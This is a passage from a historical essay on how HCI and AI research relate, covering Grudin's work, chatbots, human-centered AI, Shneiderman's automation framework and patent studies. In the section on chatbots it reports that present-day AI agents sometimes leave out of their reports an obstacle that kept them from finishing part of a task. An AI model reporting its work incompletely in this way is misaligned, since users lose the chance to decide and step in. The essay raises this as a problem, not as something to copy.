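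TurboTax raises the same doubt. Farooq and Grudin wondered whether its opening question about the user's feelings was meant to reduce anxiety or to find out how willing the user was to pay for additional services. They thought either would make sense for a designer who saw the relationship as a partnership. Most people would think less of a human adviser who asked about their feelings to find out whether they would pay for more services.

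They became a little more cautious within months. In 2016 they asked whether it was creepy that people do not know what their devices do at night, and answered, "Not really, not anymore." In their 2017 text for a discussion session at the CHI conference in Denver, they answered "Not necessarily" and added that doing this well would take an intense effort to understand what people expect from partnerships. They also left open whether a machine should try to infer a user's intentions during use or simply embody its designers' understanding of people.

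### The 2017 panel

Farooq and Grudin organized a panel at the same conference with Shneiderman, Maes and the HCI researcher Xiangshi Ren. Its title, *Human Computer Integration versus Powerful Tools*, contrasted integration with augmenting people through better tools. In their abstract, the five proposed to debate whether integration was necessary and desirable, or whether it could undermine people's self-efficacy (their belief in their own ability to do something) and control, and make machines less predictable. The abstract does not attribute these objections to anyone, but they closely resemble Shneiderman's 1997 arguments.

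The loss of predictability is sometimes worth accepting. Arya's alarm is less predictable than an ordinary one, but she may still be glad it woke her in time for the meeting. Designers can limit the loss of control by leaving people another way to do the task, as TurboTax does with its forms.

Self-efficacy is harder to protect, because people may lose it even when the software works well. Someone who has relied on TurboTax for ten years may no longer feel able to file a tax return without it. Maes was content to leave her car to a mechanic, but her example only addresses people who never wanted to learn the skill, not those who wanted to keep it and find they have lost it. Farooq and Grudin offered no evidence on how often that loss happens.

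The term "integration" later took on a more physical meaning. In 2016 Farooq and Grudin had set aside cyborgs and brain-computer interfaces, which they said "may come later". *Next Steps for Human-Computer Integration* (2020) made joining computers to the human body part of an emerging field, and a later monograph described this as the field's goal. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Human-Computer Integration* (2022), by Semertzidis, Fang and colleagues including Maes, looked back to the 2017 panel as a starting point. This research does not settle the question Grudin had raised, because a device attached to someone's body may be entirely under that person's control, while software on a distant server may act on its own.

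### Chatbots and the need for people

Grudin retired just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT and Chat History* (2023), he compared programs based on large language models with earlier generations of conversational software. He drew on his 2019 paper with Richard Jacques, "Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence". A humbot is a chatbot teamed with people who handle the requests it can't.

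Facebook's M shows why such teams were needed. Facebook announced M in 2015 as a chatbot that would handle purchases, travel and restaurant reservations, which set off a rush to build others. By 2017, companies that provided chatbot platforms reported about a million chatbots worldwide. M relied on people to complete any non-routine task. Facebook hoped to study these exceptions and automate them, but there were too many, and it shut M down in January 2018. Grudin's team built a chatbot that year, which also failed.

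This history is better evidence about automation than anything in the 2016 article, because companies tried to remove the people and could not. One business built a chatbot to replace low-paid employees who did routine tasks. It was unhappy to learn that it would still need people involved, as well as highly paid engineers to maintain the program. As in Licklider's semi-automatic systems, people stayed because the automation was incomplete, not because the design included a human partner. Such a partnership may last only until the software improves.

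Grudin found language models impressive, but "startlingly unreliable" in some areas. Earlier conversational programs could deflect questions they couldn't answer. Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, could respond to a question about Sylvia Plath by asking whether she reminded the user of their mother. Users expect accurate answers from language models, but those answers can sound confident and be false, so users have to learn where a model is likely to be wrong.

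Farooq and Grudin warned in 2016 about software that seems knowledgeable but is ignorant of related matters, and language models fit that description well. They also wrote that a good digital partner comes with no instruction manual. By 2023 Grudin thought people would need time to learn to use language models effectively, and he feared that many students would not be in a position to develop the skill.

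He also pointed out that the models knew nothing about the person they were talking to. He had seen the effect with Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that had more than a million users before the company retired it. People who spent hours talking to Zo tended to give up sooner, perhaps because it remembered nothing they had told it the day before. Grudin expected useful models of individual users to be difficult to create, partly because of privacy rules. Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next, which has narrowed this gap, but stored facts about a person still fall far short of what a spouse knows.

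By the standards of 2016, the ChatGPT of early 2023 was hardly a partner. It could discuss almost anything, but it worked by stimulus and response, answering each message and then waiting for the next. The agents of 2026 are much closer to integration because they can work for hours between instructions.

They also create a problem that Farooq and Grudin did not foresee. A user who was away while an agent worked depends on its report, and agents sometimes fail to mention an obstacle that kept them from doing part of the task. A husband who finds there is no soy sauce will normally say so before dinner. If an agent leaves out something similar, the user does not know there is a decision to make, and so loses the chance to step in that made the relationship a partnership.

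Grudin's published comments on language models end in the spring of 2023, before agents built on them were in wide use, so his view of these agents is unknown. He wrote in March of that year that prediction was not possible. He also used *HCI History*, a page on his website, to announce a course for the April CHI conference on what the field had and had not anticipated.

In the 2023 article, Grudin was most concerned about consequences that nobody had yet identified. He expected the first threats to come from malevolent people using AI, not from AI itself. A former colleague who managed a team fighting phishing and spam told him that the attackers were ahead and using ChatGPT to overwhelm existing defenses. This is a problem for what he wrote in 2009, because a spammer controls the tool and fully understands the context.

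## How advocates of human-centered AI use the divide

Human-centered AI (HCAI) is an approach to AI design that aims to strengthen human abilities and keep people in control. Its advocates often describe a gap between people who build AI and people who study its users. This can sound like Grudin's history, but they seldom cite him, and those who do mostly cite him for other points. Grudin explained why two research fields had grown apart and expected them to come together, while HCAI advocates are more interested in changing how developers build AI now.

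### Who cites Grudin

Wei Xu, a psychologist and HCI specialist, has spent years promoting HCAI to other HCI professionals. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), Xu, Dainoff and colleagues cite three works that Grudin wrote or co-wrote. They cite a 1995 survey to support their account of how HCI began, and his 2005 history for the claim that human-centered design has been the main theme of the CHI conferences since 1983. They take the phrase "stimulus-response" from his 2016 article with Farooq and apply it to software without AI.

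None of these citations is about AI and HCI growing apart. Xu and colleagues cite Lieberman's 2009 essay, among other sources, when they complain that AI specialists study algorithms and neglect users' needs. They do not cite Grudin's essay on the divide, which appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. Xu's later overviews of HCAI do not cite Grudin at all.

Neither does Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He refers readers to a book by the journalist John Markoff for the history of the rivalry between artificial intelligence and "intelligence augmentation". *Usable intelligent interactive systems* (Spaulding, Gajos and colleagues, 2009) announced a meeting at CHI on the "apparent gap" between AI and HCI, and quoted Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who had moved to HCI.

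*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, dates the split to the 1960s. It describes Licklider as wanting a teammate and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, as wanting tools that people control. This exaggerates the difference. Licklider expected people to set the goals and judge the results, which doesn't fit the "co-equal" partnership that the review attributes to him.

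Advocates of HCAI therefore came to the idea of a divide in several ways, so an author whose argument resembles Grudin's did not necessarily get it from him.

### Xu's version of the 1980s

Xu's main historical argument is that AI is now where personal computers were in the 1980s. When personal computers appeared, their developers concentrated on the technology and ignored ordinary users. The users' difficulties became obvious as the machines spread, and specialists in human factors, psychology and computer science created HCI in response. Xu and colleagues think the consequences will be much worse if AI developers ignore users again. They cite a database of more than 1,000 AI incidents, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition error that led to the arrest of an innocent person. The database shows that AI can do serious harm, but not how much of that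 harm earlier attention to users would have prevented.

Grudin described the same decade differently. In his history, AI goes through repeated booms and busts, and HCI does best when AI is out of favor. In Xu's account, developers repeatedly neglect the users of new technologies, and the resulting failures create a demand for HCI. A present-day AI boom should therefore slow HCI down if Grudin is right about the cycle, but help it if Xu is right. Xu also leaves out the AI boom of the 1980s, which was under way while HCI was establishing itself.

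Xu and Dainoff (2023), in *Enabling human-centered AI*, describe fifty years of collaboration between the two fields rather than estrangement. When AI research was stuck, HCI often supplied new ideas and uses for AI, such as voice input. They worry about how people work together on projects. Many HCI professionals join an AI project only after someone else has defined the requirements, when AI specialists can easily ignore their advice. Some AI specialists believe that voice input has already solved the old usability problems, and HCI professionals often know too little about AI to offer useful designs.

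Xu and Dainoff make nine recommendations. They want AI developers to adopt HCI's cycle of building a prototype, testing it on users and revising it, including when they train algorithms and check them for bias. They want HCI professionals to learn how AI works, and universities to offer combinations such as an AI major with a social science minor. They also call for joint work on ethics, because many AI engineers have no training in it and treat it as another technical problem.

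These problems could persist in companies even if academic researchers in the two fields worked together closely, and there are signs that the researchers already did. In May 2021, Xu and colleagues searched four databases for work from the previous ten years on how people interact with AI systems and found about 890 relevant papers. This count doesn't show how many came from joint teams, but two fields that ignored each other would hardly have produced so much research on their common subject.

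### Shneiderman's two goals

In a 2020 article, Shneiderman places the divide within AI itself, between the "two grand goals" of emulating people and building useful applications. The first goal leads to intelligent agents, simulated teammates and humanoid robots. For the second, he prefers what he calls supertools, along with remotely operated devices and appliances that do much by themselves but remain under their users' control.

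Grudin began his 2009 essay with a similar contrast, between building a rival to human intelligence and improving applications. He went on to ask who would pay for each goal and how long they would wait, whereas Shneiderman uses the distinction to advise designers.

Ben Shneiderman attributes the divide to differences in how people think. In his essay *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), he traces AI to the rationalism of Aristotle, with its faith in logic and clear categories, and human-centered AI to the empiricism of Leonardo da Vinci, who learned from observing birds and flowing water. Shneiderman himself moved from rationalism toward empiricism. As a student of mathematics and physics, he wrote enthusiastically about AI. Then he taught data processing at a community college and saw how differently people struggled with things that seemed obvious to him.

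Grudin also contrasted AI researchers' preference for logic with HCI researchers' acceptance of ambiguity, but he gave at least as much weight to sponsors and the price of computers. The distinction matters because cheaper hardware can bring together researchers whom expensive machines had kept apart, but it will not make rationalist researchers interested in observing users.

Shneiderman's philosophical labels fit current AI poorly. He classes machine learning as rationalist because its developers trust algorithms and statistics. But a language model gets its abilities from enormous amounts of messy human writing, not from axioms, and its developers find out much of what it can do by testing it.

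### High automation with high control

Shneiderman's framework responds to a scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Each step up shifts control from the person to the machine. Shneiderman had repeated this idea in his own textbook, but by 2020 he considered it a mistake. He replaced the single scale with two, one for automation and one for human control, so a design can be high on both.

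His most detailed example is a device that gives morphine to patients after surgery. He describes four designs:

| Automation | Human control | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount of medicine. |
| High | Low | A machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |
| Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. The device enforces a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. |
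| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose from sensor readings and data about the patient and the disease. Staff in a control center monitor hundreds of devices. |

The fully automatic machine's weakness is that sensors do not measure how much pain a patient feels. The last design relies on the patient to judge the pain and on software to calculate a safe dose. It also explains to patients why it limits their medicine.

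But the patient may have less control in the last design than with the simple trigger. The patient decides when to ask, but the software decides how much to give. Some of the control has also passed to the staff in the control center, who count as humans in the framework but may not want what the patient wants. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a company can claim that almost any product is high in human control, and the claim will be hard to disprove.

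The framework does establish that more automation need not mean less control. In 2020 Shneiderman noted that phone cameras still sometimes focus on the wrong thing, as his own camera had at CHI 97, but that users can now touch what they want in focus. The phone does far more automatically than the old camera did, and it also gives its user more control.

He does not want every product to be high on both scales. Airbags and pacemakers must act faster than anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation. The flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

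Shneiderman's advice to designers still rests on the principles of direct manipulation. These principles suit a camera well but are harder to apply to an agent that works on a program for several hours, because nobody watches most of its steps, even if every step is reversible.

### Teammates and shared control

Shneiderman writes that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, reports the critics' main reply, which is that he confuses "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A program can cooperate with people on a problem where each depends on what the other does, without anyone pretending that the program is a person. Maes relied on much the same distinction when she compared agents to people in 1997.

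The reply answers Shneiderman's complaint about machines that imitate people. It addresses his concern about responsibility less well, because a program, unlike a human teammate, cannot be held accountable for its share of the work. CHI held another panel on the dispute in 2021, called "Designing AI to Work WITH or FOR People?" The panelists included Shneiderman, Maes and Xiangshi Ren, who had all been on the 2017 panel with Grudin. The organizers contrasted AI as a supertool with AI as a collaborator.

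Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts Shneiderman's concern that talk of teams could lead designers to give up human control, but still expects AI systems to become collaborators, provided people keep the leading role and make the final decisions. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, calls AI's dual role "tool + collaborator".

Xu thus adds a rule that Farooq and Grudin had left out of their account of human-computer integration, which is that the person prevails when the person and the software disagree. The rule is a sensible default but does not work everywhere. An airbag, to use Shneiderman's example, has to deploy before anyone could make a decision. In other cases people have the authority to overrule the software but use it badly, as the radiology evidence below suggests.

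The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer offers a more practical compromise in "Agency plus automation" (2019). Heer wants people and algorithms to work on a shared representation of the possible actions. For example, when someone cleaning up a data table selects some text, the program suggests several ways to transform the whole column. The person can preview the results and choose or edit a suggestion. The program takes some initiative, as Maes wanted, but its suggestions remain visible and the user decides which to apply, as Shneiderman wanted. Heer's work also covers data visualization and translation, and Shneiderman praised it for using automation to support human control.

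Heer's approach explains who decides what more clearly than either "supertool" or "teammate" does. But it requires someone to be there to choose, and people who delegate a task because they have no time for it will not want to approve every step.

### What the patents show

HCI researchers Marios Constantinides and Daniele Quercia think HCAI has largely failed to influence industry. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025), they base this view on two earlier papers they wrote with colleagues about 24,758 AI patents from roughly a decade. The first, from 2024, compared the wording of the patents with descriptions of the tasks in American jobs to find which tasks each invention might affect.

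Patents that build on existing technology mostly matched predictable tasks that people do alone. More disruptive patents matched mental and unpredictable tasks, which were also mostly done alone. Few patents of either kind were closely related to tasks that people do together. In healthcare, the researchers found more patents for tasks such as automatically analyzing MRI scans and blood vessels than for helping doctors plan a patient's treatment.

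Constantinides and Quercia conclude that the vast majority of AI patents are geared more toward replacing people than helping them. They give no percentage, and their method does not fully support the conclusion. A patent for analyzing MRI scans matches a radiologist's task whether the program is meant to replace or assist the radiologist. People who work alone can also use an assistant. Constantinides and Quercia concede that the line between automation and augmentation is blurry.

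Constantinides and Quercia blame the way companies and universities reward work. Companies gain quickly from cutting labor costs and serving more customers with fewer staff, while the benefits of making workers more capable arrive later and are harder to measure. Universities reward novelty more than practical effect. They also mention that most patents come from men, which they think favors values such as efficiency and control, and that systems that augment people are harder to design. Their proposed remedies include research labs inside companies, open-source prototypes for particular jobs, and academic rewards for research that reaches practice.

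They do not cite Grudin, but their approach is closer to his than Xu's or Shneiderman's is, because they ask who provides the money and what the funder wants. In Grudin's history, however, industry paid for CHI, while in their account it pays for AI that removes the need for people. Both can be true, because a software company has to please its customers, who may be consumers using the software themselves or employers paying wages.

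Constantinides and Quercia argue that HCI has little effect on industry, reporting that patents cite only 13.4 percent of papers from conferences sponsored by SIGCHI, compared with 25 percent in fields such as computer vision. Their source, a 2023 study by Hancheng Cao and colleagues, is more encouraging than this comparison suggests, because it found that patents cited HCI papers somewhat more often than papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. The study also found that patents typically cite HCI papers about ten years after publication, so most work under the name of HCAI is too recent to judge well by patent citations.

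The radiology study they mention is a more serious problem for HCAI. In an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI system was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled its confident predictions and relied on its uncertain ones when their own judgment was better. Constantinides and Quercia present this as a lesson in designing for augmentation, and better design might help. But the radiologists had the final say, as Xu recommends, and they did not use it well. A hospital that saw these results could reasonably conclude that automation was the better investment for some scans.

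### Has the AI boom held HCI back?

AI attracted more money and attention in the 2020s than ever before, and the CHI conference has also grown quickly. It received about 3,200 papers in 2023, 4,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025. If Grudin's cycle still operated, HCI should have slowed down during this boom, so on this measure Xu's version of history fits better than Grudin's.

The submission numbers are only partial evidence against Grudin's argument, which was about money, faculty posts and talent. Submissions measure none of these directly. The leading AI conferences grew even faster, so HCI may still have lost ground relative to AI. Some of the growth may also have come from language models making papers easier to write. But HCI's main conference grew by more than half in two years, so it would be hard to describe the field as short of resources because of AI.

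Grudin's other prediction, made in 2009, was that HCI researchers would take up AI once it ran on ordinary machines, and it explains the growth better. Anyone with a web browser can now use a language model, and many HCI researchers have written about them. An AI boom can now give HCI researchers something to study as well as compete with them for funding.

In *Research as Resistance*, Sramek and Yatani (2025) argue that HCI often contributes a large body of literature to waves of technological hype, using generative AI as their example, and that researchers should counteract these waves instead. Grudin had feared that AI researchers' exaggerated claims would drive away researchers in neighboring fields, but Sramek and Yatani describe HCI researchers adding to the hype.

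The boom has also made HCI researchers less sure of their field's boundaries. *What is (H)CI* (Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) proposed a workshop on what HCI is and why the "human" in its name matters as generative AI spreads. In the 1980s, researchers had to defend interface work against the belief that intelligent machines would soon make it unnecessary. Today's HCI researchers have to explain what they contribute that an AI researcher interested in users does not.
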